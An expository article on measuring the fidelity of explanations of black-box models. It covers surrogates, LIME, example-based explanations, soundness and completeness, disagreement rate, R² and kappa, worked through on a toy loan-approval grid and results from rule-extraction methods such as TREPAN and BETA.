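# Measuring whether an explanation matches the model it explains: soundness, completeness and disagreement with the black box

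## Black boxes, surrogates and explanatory examples

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine learning that tries to make the behaviour of complicated models understandable to people. Much of this work starts with a trained model that predicts well, but nobody can follow how it gets from inputs to outputs. Researchers or developers then build a simpler account of the model, such as a short list of rules or a few illustrative cases. Such an account can be easy to read and still misdescribe the model. Fidelity is the usual name for how correctly and how fully an explanation describes the model. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) gathered 362 publications that introduced measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Of those groups, 21 bear at least partly on fidelity, more than on any other property.

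### Black boxes and why people explain them

A predictive model is a function that takes an input, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, and returns an output, such as "approve" or "reject". The model is a black box if people can query it (give it inputs and see the outputs) but cannot follow what happens in between. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two reasons a model may be a black box. The function may be too complicated for any human to understand, as deep neural networks tend to be, or a company may own it and keep it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release, is secret and uses more than 130 factors.

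Developers often expect a model simple enough to read to have worse predictive performance than a black box. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, cite this trade-off as a motive for explaining models after training instead. Rudin thinks the trade-off is largely a myth for structured data with meaningful features, and points out that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS does. But that argument is about whether to use black boxes at all, and many are already in use.

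People want different things from an explanation. According to Markus and colleagues, clinicians want to check whether a model relies on appropriate features, and they have to justify decisions to patients and colleagues. Researchers may hope to learn something new from the patterns a model has found. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three aims for the person affected by a decision: understanding why it was made, finding grounds to contest it, and knowing what to change to get a better result next time.

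### Surrogates: a simpler model as the explanation

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to a black box's outputs and offered as its explanation. To build one, a developer runs the black box on a collection of inputs and records its outputs, then trains a readable model (a decision tree, a few if-then rules, a weighted sum of a few features) to reproduce them. This is ordinary training, except that the targets are the black box's outputs instead of what really happened to the patients or borrowers.

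A global surrogate covers all inputs. Markus and colleagues describe a case in which researchers extracted a decision tree from a model that predicts the risk of type II diabetes. A reader can follow the tree's questions about a patient from the top down to a predicted risk. The researchers used the tree to examine the effect of age and the differences between patients of different health-care providers.

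A local surrogate covers only the surroundings of one input. The best-known method for making one is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Their opening example is a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by leaving parts of it out, queries the black box on each copy, gives the copies closest to the original the most weight, and fits a small linear model to the results. The doctor then sees a short list: sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

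L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where f is the black box, π is a weight that shrinks with distance from the original input, L is the weighted disagreement between f and g (squared differences, in the linear version), and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Both terms matter. A more complicated g could often follow f more closely, but at some point nobody could read it. And a close match near one patient implies nothing about patients elsewhere, since features that matter in one region may not matter in another.

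### Examples as the explanation

Other explanations contain no model at all. They consist of particular inputs, and the reader has to draw the lesson from them.

A prototype is an input that stands for many others. A bank might explain a rejection to an applicant by describing a typical rejected applicant with similar income and debts. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that prototypes alone rarely convey the full range of cases. Their method therefore also picks out "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes fail to represent, such as a rejected applicant with a high income and hardly any debt.

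A counterfactual is a version of the input, ideally changed as little as possible, that gets a different output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who is refused a loan on an annual income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have secured it. Several counterfactuals can be true of one decision (a smaller debt might also have secured the loan). The one with the smallest change is not always the most useful, because some things about a person are easier to change than others.

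An influential training case is one whose removal from the training data would noticeably change a prediction. Retraining the model without each case in turn would take far too long, so Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect from derivatives. In one demonstration they predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using about 20,000 patients and 127 features. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so that three of the remaining four had, and the retrained model misclassified many children in the test set. Inspecting the model's coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child. The influence calculation did reveal it, because for a misclassified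 child, each of the four remaining children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The method requires the training data and the model's gradients, which someone who can only query the model does not have.

### Fidelity, accuracy and plausibility

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the model it explains. It differs from accuracy, which is how well the model's outputs match the world, and from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Any of these can be high while another is low.

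Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, compute a surrogate's fidelity with the same scores as its accuracy, but compare the surrogate's outputs with the black box's instead of with the true outcomes. Copying the black box's mistakes therefore raises a surrogate's fidelity, so Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, insists on assessing fidelity and accuracy separately.

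Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to show why an explanation should faithfully reflect a model's errors. The classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies from 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. The researchers then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with LIME's, which highlighted the snow. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a feature it might be using rose from 12 to 25. The sample is small, but the explanation was useful because it matched the faulty model. An explanation that highlighted the ears and muzzle would have looked more sensible but hidden the fault.

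A plausible explanation can be dangerous when it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst case of all. They also warn against inferring fidelity from an explanation's usefulness to people. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) raises the same concern about language models, whose fluent explanations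 of their own behavior can obscure spurious correlations.

An explanation looks odd either because the model is odd or because the explanation is wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues note that a person cannot tell which by looking at the explanation alone.

### Why there is usually no answer key

Researchers test a model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with known outcomes. Testing its explanations the same way would require a list of the model's true reasons, which normally nobody has. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to mark its explanations, they would not need the explanations. Asking experts for the right reasons does not help, because experts know how *they* would decide. Marking explanations against experts' reasons rewards plausibility and penalises a truthful account of a badly behaved model.

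Comparing explanations with each other is not enough either. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran four standard explanation methods on a neural network's prediction that a person was diabetic. SHAP counted the person's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients counted it as evidence for diabetes. If both methods measure the same thing, at most one of them can be right, and the disagreement does not show which.

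Researchers can test an explanation method on a model in which they have planted a known rule or flaw, so they know what a correct explanation should say. *Pando* (2026) trains language models on a known decision rule, in some versions with written rationales that describe a different rule. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a similar test on medical models with planted flaws. These tests are valuable, but they check a method only on models built for the purpose. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that people most need interpretability tools where no other method can check the answer.

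Anyone with query access can compare the black box's outputs with a surrogate's without knowing the model's reasons. The clinical audit also made this comparison. On test inputs, the language model's surrogates differed from the audited models by an average of 0.126 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that a probability implies), and an analyst's surrogates differed by 0.186. Most measures of surrogate fidelity compare outputs in this way. Whether agreement in outputs is good evidence of agreement in reasons is a separate and harder question.

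### The loan grid

A toy black box called the loan grid, small enough to check completely, makes the measures easier to follow. Each applicant has an income i and a debt d, both whole numbers from 1 to 10, so there are 100 possible applicants. The black box approves an applicant when i exceeds d, except that it rejects the four applicants with an income of 9 or 10 and a debt of 1 or 2. In the table, A marks an approval, a dot marks an ordinary rejection, and X marks one of the four exceptions.

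| d \ i | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| **9** | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | A |
| **8** | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | A | A |
| **7** | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | A | A | A |
| **6** | · | · | · | · | · | · | A | A | A | A |
| **5** | · | · | · | · | · | A | A | A | A | A |
| **4** | · | · | · | · | A | A | A | A | A | A |
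| **3** | · | · | · | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| **2** | · | · | A | A | A | A | A | A | X | X |
| **1** | · | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | X | X |

Income exceeds debt in 45 cells. Take away the four exceptions and the black box approves 41 applicants and rejects 59.

The main surrogate is the global, one-line rule "approve when i exceeds d". Its output differs from the black box's for only those four applicants. The rule is also more plausible than what the black box actually does, since few people would expect a lender to refuse its richest and least indebted customers. If all four would have repaid, the surrogate makes better lending decisions than the black box, but it still misdescribes the black box for the people who have most reason to ask why they were refused.

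### The input space and the evaluation distribution

The input space is the set of all inputs the black box could receive, including those absent from any dataset. For the loan grid, it is the 100 cells. For most real models, it is far too large to check in full, so anyone comparing an explanation with the black box has to choose which inputs to use and how much weight to give each. The evaluation distribution expresses these weights as probabilities, one for each input, that add up to 1.

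The choice of evaluation distribution can decide the result. If each cell of the loan grid has a probability of 0.01, the four exceptions count as much as any other applicants. If the bank instead tests the surrogate on last year's applicants, and none of them had a high income and a tiny debt, the four cells get probability zero and the surrogate looks perfect, though neither it nor the black box has changed. Burger therefore defines fidelity only relative to a stated evaluation distribution, and keeps that distribution separate from the one from which the inputs for fitting the surrogate were drawn.

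Made-up inputs can fill the gaps in a dataset, but many of them may be impossible. Burger generated variations on 250 real people from American census records by adding random noise to five numerical features, including age, weekly hours and capital gains and losses. About 73% of the results were physically impossible, for example because they had negative capital gains. Preserving the correlations between features did not help (73.20% against 72.86%). The high rate is not very surprising, because most people have no capital gains or losses. Noise added to zero gives a negative value half the time, so these two features will produce at least one impossible value in about three cases out of four.

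Impossible inputs are easy to rule out in principle, but researchers disagree about inputs that are possible yet unlike anything in the data. Rawal and colleagues, writing about explanations that rank features, hold that an explanation's score should not change when the black box's behaviour on such inputs changes. Burger is more permissive, arguing that describing a model's behaviour among plausible cases and probing hypothetical changes are different purposes that may call for different distributions. On the loan grid, a manager summarising last year's decisions could reasonably ignore the corner where nobody applied, but an auditor would need to include it to find out what will happen to the next rich applicant with a small debt.

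## Soundness and completeness

An explanation can misdescribe a black box by containing something false or by leaving something out. The one-line surrogate for the loan grid, "approve when income exceeds debt", gives a prediction for all 100 applicants and is wrong about four. Suppose the bank instead disclosed only that it rejects applicants with an income of 9 or 10 and a debt of 1 or 2. That rule is true, but the other 96 applicants learn nothing from it. Researchers usually call an explanation sound if it contains nothing false and complete if it leaves nothing out, although they disagree about what each word covers.

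### Two words from logic

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, borrowed the terms "soundness" and "completeness" from formal logic. In logic, a deductive system is sound if every statement it can generate is true, and complete if it can generate every true statement. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is truthful about the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it describes all of the system ("the whole truth"). Unlike the logical properties, these come in degrees. Completeness is worth little without soundness in either field; in logic, for example, a system that generates every statement, true or false, is complete.

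The researchers wanted to know how far they could simplify the explanations of a music recommender. The recommender picked artists by finding 15 listeners with similar tastes, and picked songs by combining the predictions of 100 decision trees. To reduce soundness, they explained the song choices with a simpler model fitted to the trees' combined outputs, such as a single decision tree or, in the crudest version, a tree with only one feature. To reduce completeness, they left out information such as the overview of the process, the recommender's confidence and some of the 15 listeners.

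Seventeen people without a background in computer science took part. Those given the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the four best scores for understanding the recommender. Those given the one-feature surrogate along with everything else had the second-best average score for understanding, but the three lowest trust scores. One of them could not see why loudness kept appearing in the explanation. These results are tentative because only four or five people saw each version.

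The participants also had trouble telling the two faults apart. Kulesza and colleagues asked them separately whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important, and the two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. People who saw unsound but complete explanations rated them lower on both accuracy and completeness. If readers cannot tell a false explanation from a partial one, researchers have to measure the two faults separately.

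### From one property to two

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) use "completeness" to cover both how accurately an explanation describes a system's operation and how much of its behaviour the explanation covers. An explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Listing all of a neural network's operations and parameters always gives a perfectly complete explanation. For ResNet, a popular image classifier, the list would contain about 50 million parameters and ten billion operations per image. Nobody could follow it, so they treat completeness and interpretability as a trade-off and want researchers to judge explanation methods across the whole range of that trade-off. They also consider it unethical to win trust with a simplified description whose limitations users cannot understand, such as showing loan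 applicants the one-line surrogate without warning them about the exceptions.

A year later, *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) argued that existing evaluations neglected completeness, so users could not tell whether they had the full explanation or whether a better one was possible.

Markus and colleagues then renamed Gilpin's property "fidelity", the more common term, and divided it into Kulesza's soundness and completeness. They defined an explanation as sound if it is truthful to the model, and complete if it describes the model's entire dynamic by providing "sufficient information to compute the output for a given input". A few months later, Zhou, Gandomi and colleagues (2021) adopted the division in *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations*. They kept the phrase about the entire dynamic but dropped the requirement about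 computing outputs, which had made completeness testable. They also found that research had concentrated on soundness, and called for more work on completeness.

### The same number under different names

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, instead call truthfulness "correctness" and distinguish two kinds of completeness. Reasoning-completeness is how much of the model's internal workings an explanation describes. Output-completeness is how far the explanation accounts for the model's outputs. For example, an explanation of an image classifier that highlights a single relevant pixel may be correct, but one pixel is probably not enough to account for the output. Highlighting the whole image is enough, but then the pixels' importance scores are probably wrong.

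The two vocabularies conflict on how to describe a surrogate's agreement with the model it explains. The one-line rule matches the loan grid on 96 of 100 applicants, which is 96% soundness by the definitions of Markus and colleagues. Nauta and colleagues classify such agreement as output-completeness and deny that it measures correctness, since a surrogate may reach the same outputs by different reasoning.

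The disagreement is about what the explanation describes. If the one-line rule describes who gets approved, it makes four false claims and can fairly be called unsound. If it is meant to describe how the black box decides, matching outputs are only weak evidence that it is right.

"Completeness" has a different meaning for attributions, which are explanations that give each feature a number for its contribution to an output. Markus and colleagues describe a property that some researchers call completeness, in which the attributions of any N features add up to the change in output from removing those features. On the loan grid, an approval can count as 1 and a rejection as 0, and removing a feature can mean setting it to 1. The black box approves an applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 3, but rejects one with an income of 1 and a debt of 1. Removing both features therefore changes the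 output by 1, so the two attributions must add up to 1.

An explanation passes this test whether it gives all the credit to income or all of it to debt. Only the test for single features (N = 1) distinguishes the two. Removing income alone turns the approval into a rejection, while removing debt alone changes nothing, so income deserves all the credit. Markus and colleagues count this property as a test of soundness, despite its name.

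*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses "completeness" in another sense, for whether a set of human-readable concepts is sufficient to explain a model's behaviour. This is close to output-completeness.

### A formal reading

Both properties become exact if one treats an explanation as a function e that assigns to each input x either a prediction of the black box's output f(x) or a blank. With inputs drawn from a stated evaluation distribution,

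completeness = P(e(x) is not blank)

soundness = P(e(x) = f(x), given that e(x) is not blank).

The product of soundness and completeness is the share of inputs that the explanation describes correctly. Soundness is undefined if the explanation leaves every input blank. Researchers who study rules call soundness "precision" and completeness "coverage". The table applies both measures to the loan grid, weighting all 100 applicants equally.

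| Explanation | Applicants covered | Covered correctly | Completeness | Soundness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve when income exceeds debt, otherwise reject | 100 | 96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Reject if income is 9 or 10 and debt is 1 or 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Reject if income does not exceed debt | 55 | 55 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Reject everyone | 100 | 59 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
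| Lookup table of all outputs | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

"Reject everyone" has a higher product of soundness and completeness than the true rule about applicants whose income does not exceed their debt. Guessing where an explanation gives no prediction can never lower the product, however bad the guess, so reporting only the product rewards guessing. It is better to report soundness and completeness separately.

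The rule about the four exceptions has by far the lowest product, but it is exactly what a reader of the one-line surrogate lacks. Together, the two describe all 100 applicants correctly. Each score depends only on the explanation itself, not on what the reader already knows.

The lookup table has perfect scores but may explain nothing. It is still useful for the loan grid, because a reader can look at 100 cells and spot the diagonal and the odd corner. But a black box with 30 yes-or-no features would need a table of more than a billion rows. Even perfect fidelity doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the explanation. The table also doesn't show how the black box arrives at its outputs, so it would score zero for reasoning-completeness.

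Examples are harder to score. Suppose the bank explains itself with two past cases: it approved an applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 3, and rejected one with an income of 3 and a debt of 8. It adds no instruction for applying them to anyone else. The scores then depend on what the reader does with the cases:

| How the reader uses the two cases | Applicants covered | Covered correctly | Completeness | Soundness | Product |
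|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As facts about those two applicants only | 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Expect the output of the case with the closer income | 100 | 71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Expect the output of the case closer in income and debt combined | 90 | 86 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

In the last row, "closer" is measured by straight-line distance on the grid. The ten applicants whose income equals their debt are equally far from both cases, so they get a blank. For the other applicants, the reader makes the same predictions as the one-line surrogate, including its four mistakes. The bank supplied the same two true facts each time, but the product ranges from 0.02 to 0.86. Soundness and completeness therefore depend on both the examples and how the reader interprets them. A surrogate is much easier to score because it includes the rule for making predictions.

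### Complete by definition?

Markus and colleagues drew up a table of which properties each type of explanation satisfies by definition, which ones researchers can measure with a general-purpose metric, and which ones had no metric. The part about fidelity comes to this:

| Type of explanation | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, if people can read it | Satisfied by definition | Satisfied by definition |
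| Surrogate, global or local | Satisfied by definition | Measurable |
| Attribution | No metric found | Measurable |
| Examples, global or local | No metric found | No metric found |

They call surrogates complete because a surrogate provides enough information to compute an output for any input, but they don't make clear whether this must be the black box's output. If it must, the one-line surrogate is incomplete because it gives the wrong output for four applicants. For example, it approves a rich applicant with a tiny debt, whom the black box rejects. If any output is enough, then even "reject everyone" is complete.

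The formal interpretation uses the loose sense of completeness, which establishes little because its formula does not include the black box f. A surrogate fitted to another bank's decisions would therefore be just as complete an explanation of this bank's decisions.

The table also has a second column, for soundness, which Markus and colleagues measure as the percentage of predictions on which the surrogate and the black box agree. The four errors show up there, so the verdict "complete" misleads only someone who reads it on its own and takes it to mean that nothing is missing.

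It is less defensible for local surrogates. Markus and colleagues count Anchors, a method whose explanations are if-then rules, among these. Each rule gives a prediction only for inputs that meet its conditions. A local linear model produces a number for any input, but it is meant to explain the black box only near one input. Counting its output far from that input as part of the explanation would credit it with completeness where nobody claims that it is sound.

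The bottom row of the table was partly out of date within months, because Zhou and colleagues listed one fidelity metric for examples. This metric, non-representativeness, measures how poorly the chosen examples represent the prediction they are meant to explain. Markus and colleagues had suggested that metrics for examples were underdeveloped because there were few example-based methods and those methods had different aims.

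### How researchers have divided their effort

Dembinsky and colleagues screened 866 works in full to arrive at the 362 publications in their review. Of the 41 groups of metrics, 18 target fidelity directly and three more do so in part. They define coverage as providing an explanation for everything that needs one, and only two groups measure it.

The ninefold gap in the number of metrics does not measure how much researchers have neglected coverage. Dembinsky and colleagues suspect that coverage has few metrics because it is easy to measure. The formal definition supports this explanation, since one only has to count the cases an explanation leaves blank, without querying the black box. Fidelity has many metrics partly because nobody has found one that everyone accepts. Dembinsky and colleagues also define fidelity more strictly than agreement in outputs, since they want explanations to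 reflect the model's true reasoning.

Several fidelity metrics now exist for explanations that use examples. Eighteen publications propose versions of prediction validity, which checks whether the model gives an example the output that the explanation claims. Two propose influence fidelity, which involves altering the model, for instance by retraining it. These metrics suit particular kinds of example, which may be why a search for one general metric found none.

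For surrogates, the review separates output faithfulness from internal faithfulness, much as Nauta and colleagues separated outputs from reasoning. Thirty-four publications propose metrics for output faithfulness, and three propose metrics for internal faithfulness.

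## The disagreement rate of a global surrogate

The simplest way to score a global surrogate is to count how often its output differs from the black box's. Let f be a black box that assigns class labels, such as "approve" and "reject", and let g be the surrogate. The disagreement rate is

δ = P(g(x) ≠ f(x)),

where the input x comes from a stated evaluation distribution. On a sample of inputs, the estimate of δ is the number of mismatches divided by the sample size. Many papers report 1 − δ instead and call it fidelity or the agreement rate. Because a global surrogate leaves no input blank, 1 − δ is also its soundness.

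With equal weight on all 100 applicants in the loan grid, "approve when i exceeds d" has a soundness score of 0.96 and therefore a disagreement rate of 4%, while "always reject" has a score of 0.59 and a rate of 41%. Another surrogate, "approve when i is at least 6", ignores debt. It approves 19 applicants whom the black box rejects and rejects ten whom the black box approves, so its disagreement rate is 29%.

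### Numerical outputs

Many black boxes return a number, such as a price or a probability. Exact matches are then rare, and researchers measure how far apart the two outputs are. The mean squared error is the average of (f(x) − g(x))². Its size depends on the units, so an error of 2 may be tiny for house prices and huge for school grades. R² removes the units:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − m)²,

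where m is the mean of the black box's outputs and both sums run over the same inputs. An R² of 1 is a perfect match. A surrogate that gives the mean for every input gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. R² therefore depends on a reference predictor (the mean), while the squared error that Burger uses for probabilities needs none.

Both measures also work on the loan grid if approvals count as 1 and rejections as 0. Each mismatch then has a squared error of 1, so the mean squared error equals the disagreement rate. The black box's outputs have a variance of 0.41 × 0.59, or about 0.242. "Approve when i exceeds d" has an R² of 1 − 0.04/0.242, or about 0.83. "Approve when i is at least 6" has an R² of about −0.20, even though it matches the black box on 71 applicants, because predicting 0.41 for every applicant gives a smaller mean squared error.

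Turning probabilities into labels hides some differences and exaggerates others. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose predicted probability of repaying is above 0.5. If the black box gives an applicant 0.51, a surrogate that gives 0.49 disagrees with it, while a surrogate that gives 0.99 agrees.

All of these measures add up some loss between the black box's output and the surrogate's, which is how *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines fidelity in general. The choice of loss determines which mismatches count most. For example, Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, divide each difference by the larger of the two outputs, so giving 2 instead of 1 adds fifty times as much loss as giving 100 instead of 99.

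### Fitting a surrogate and scoring it

Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, wanted to know which qualities of a school essay go with a high score from an automated marker. They trained six neural networks as markers, one for each combination of three writing prompts and two traits. For each network they then did the following:

1. They ran the network on about 12,700 essays and recorded its scores.
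2. They described every essay with 61 readable features, such as average sentence length and the share of academic words.
3. They set aside a random 20% of the essays.
4. On the other 80%, they trained a random forest (the average of many decision trees, in this case 100) to predict the network's score from the features.
5. They compared the forest's predictions with the network's scores on the 20% they had set aside.

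The resulting R² was between 0.81 and 0.95 for the six networks.

The third step matters because a flexible surrogate can memorise the outputs it was trained on. On the loan grid, a surrogate could store the black box's outputs for 80 applicants and reject the other 20. Its disagreement rate would be zero on the 80 and roughly 41% on the rest. Scoring the surrogate on held-out inputs exposes this, although the score is subject to sampling error when the held-out set is small.

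Hemenway and Wolfe also tried three simpler surrogates, each a linear regression on at most ten summary scores. Their R² ranged from 0.26 to 0.86. It was measured on the same essays used to fit the regressions, which normally inflates R², but the effect should be negligible with so few summary scores and so many essays. The forest was the closest match for all six networks.

However, the forest is too large for people to read, with 100 trees, each up to ten questions deep. So Hemenway and Wolfe ranked the features by SHAP values, which divide the credit for each of the forest's predictions among the features. The R² of 0.81 to 0.95 measures the forest's fidelity, and the ranking has no fidelity score.

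### Three methods for extracting rules and trees

Researchers have scored surrogates this way for three decades. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, a method that turns a neural network into a decision tree. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm has fewer examples to work with further down the tree, because each question splits them into smaller groups. TREPAN can generate new inputs that reach the current branch and use the network to label them, so it considers at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each question.

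TREPAN also decides where to grow the tree by looking at disagreement. For each possible branch n, it computes

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the branch times the disagreement rate among them. This is the branch's contribution to the disagreement rate of the whole tree. TREPAN expands the branch with the largest contribution first and stops at 15 questions at the latest, to keep the tree readable.

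Craven and Shavlik tested the trees on four tasks. The table shows each model's accuracy on the test cases and the disagreement rate between the extracted tree and the network. C4.5 is a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data.

| Task | Network | C4.5 tree | TREPAN tree | TREPAN's disagreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 5.9 |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 14.3 |
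| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 7.6 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 4.1 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, and the difference was significant on all but the promoter task. The extracted trees also contained fewer tests.

*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) introduced BETA, a method that produces if-then rules in two levels. The outer conditions pick out a group, such as people over 50, and the inner rules describe how the black box labels people in that group. BETA searches for rules with a low disagreement count, which is the number of people who meet a rule's conditions but get a different label from the black box than from the rule, summed over all the rules.

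This count differs from the disagreement rate because it counts a person twice if they meet the conditions of two wrong rules and leaves out anyone whom no rule covers. On the loan grid, the single rule "reject if income does not exceed debt" has a count of zero, but it leaves 45 applicants without a prediction. BETA therefore also rewards coverage and penalises overlap between rules. For the final score, the researchers gave uncovered people a default label and computed the ordinary agreement rate.

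In one test, BETA approximated a five-layer neural network that predicted depression, using the health records of about 33,000 people. Its rules agreed with the network on about 85% of people with ten conditions on average, while the other methods compared needed at least 20 to reach that level. In a study with 33 participants, people who saw BETA's rules answered 94.5% of questions about the model correctly, against 89.2% and 83.7% for two other kinds of rules. To answer the sample question, participants had to work out what followed from the rules shown. At 85% agreement, a reader who understood the rules perfectly could still be wrong about the network's prediction for about one person in seven.

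The tree for diabetes risk that Markus and colleagues describe comes from Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. Like TREPAN, their method makes up new inputs for each branch, but it draws them from a distribution that it has fitted to the training data as a whole. For tasks with two classes, they measured fidelity by the F1 score,

F1 = 2a / (2a + b),

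where a is the number of inputs that both models put in the class of interest and b is the number on which they disagree. On the loan grid, with approvals as the class of interest, "approve when i exceeds d" has an F1 score of 82/86, or 0.95.

Their trees followed the black box more closely than trees from CART, another standard algorithm, on all 12 additional benchmarks, with F1 scores of 0.842 to 0.997 against 0.818 to 0.967 for CART. When the black box predicted students' grades, the root mean squared error between the tree's predictions and the black box's was 0.6 grade points for a random forest and 2.1 for a neural network. The same method can thus explain one black box well and another poorly, even when both do the same task.

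The random forest for diabetes risk was a poor predictor, with an F1 score of 0.24 against the patients' true outcomes. In a workshop paper on the same method, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), Bastani and colleagues count a better approximation as a better interpretation even when the black box predicts poorly. They also write that a tree that approximates the black box well "mirrors the computation" inside it. This is a stronger claim, because two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Two trees that they extracted from the diabetes forest typically had the same question at only 67% of corresponding points, even when they used 20,000 made-up inputs to choose each question.

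### When one output is rare

Suppose a bank's fraud model flags 200 of 10,000 transactions. A surrogate that always predicts "not fraud" disagrees with the model on only those 200, or 2%. This disagreement rate is lower than that of any surrogate for the loan grid, but the surrogate is useless because people want to know which transactions the model flags.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two models would reach by chance:

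κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the observed agreement rate and c is the rate to expect if each model gave out its labels at random, at its usual frequencies. On the loan grid, the black box approves 41% of applicants and "approve when i exceeds d" approves 45%. By chance they would both approve 0.41 × 0.45 of the applicants and both reject 0.59 × 0.55, so c = 0.509. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.509)/(1 − 0.509), or 0.92. "Approve when i is at least 6" approves half of the applicants, so c = 0.5 and kappa is (0.71 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.42. A surrogate that always gives the same answer has a kappa of zero, however rarely it disagrees.

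Kappa is a single number, so it does not show which class the surrogate gets wrong, but separate rates for each class do. In the table, "positive" means an approval on the loan grid and a flag in the fraud case. The last surrogate flags 150 of the 200 transactions that the fraud model flags, and another 150 that the model does not flag.

| Surrogate | Disagreement rate | Agreement where the black box says positive | Agreement where it says negative | Kappa |
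|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve when i exceeds d | 4% | 100% | 93% | 0.92 |
| Approve when i is at least 6 | 29% | 76% | 68% | 0.42 |
| Always reject | 41% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Never fraud | 2% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Flags 300 transactions | 2% | 75% | 98.5% | 0.59 |

The two fraud surrogates have the same disagreement rate, but one finds three quarters of the flags and the other finds none. Even the rates by class can make a surrogate look better than it is. The last surrogate has a rate of 98.5% for one class, but the fraud model lets through half of the 300 transactions that the surrogate flags. This share is also worth reporting when a class is rare.

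The online catalogue of DFKI, the German research centre where Dembinsky and colleagues work, lists fidelity by class as a measure for imbalanced data, with classes formed from either the black box's predictions or the true labels. Grouping by prediction is the natural choice for explaining which transactions the model flags. Grouping by true label shows whether the surrogate follows the model on real frauds, including those the model misses.

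### Disagreement and accuracy

A low disagreement rate guarantees that the surrogate and the black box are about equally accurate. Whenever they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so they must disagree on every input where only one of them is right. Let a be the share of inputs on which only the black box is right, and b the share on which only the surrogate is. These inputs do not overlap and they are all disagreements, so a + b ≤ δ. The difference between the two accuracies is a − b, and therefore

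|accuracy of f − accuracy of g| = |a − b| ≤ a + b ≤ δ.

On the loan grid, the two accuracies can differ by at most four percentage points. They differ by four if all the exceptions would have repaid, and are equal if two of them would have.

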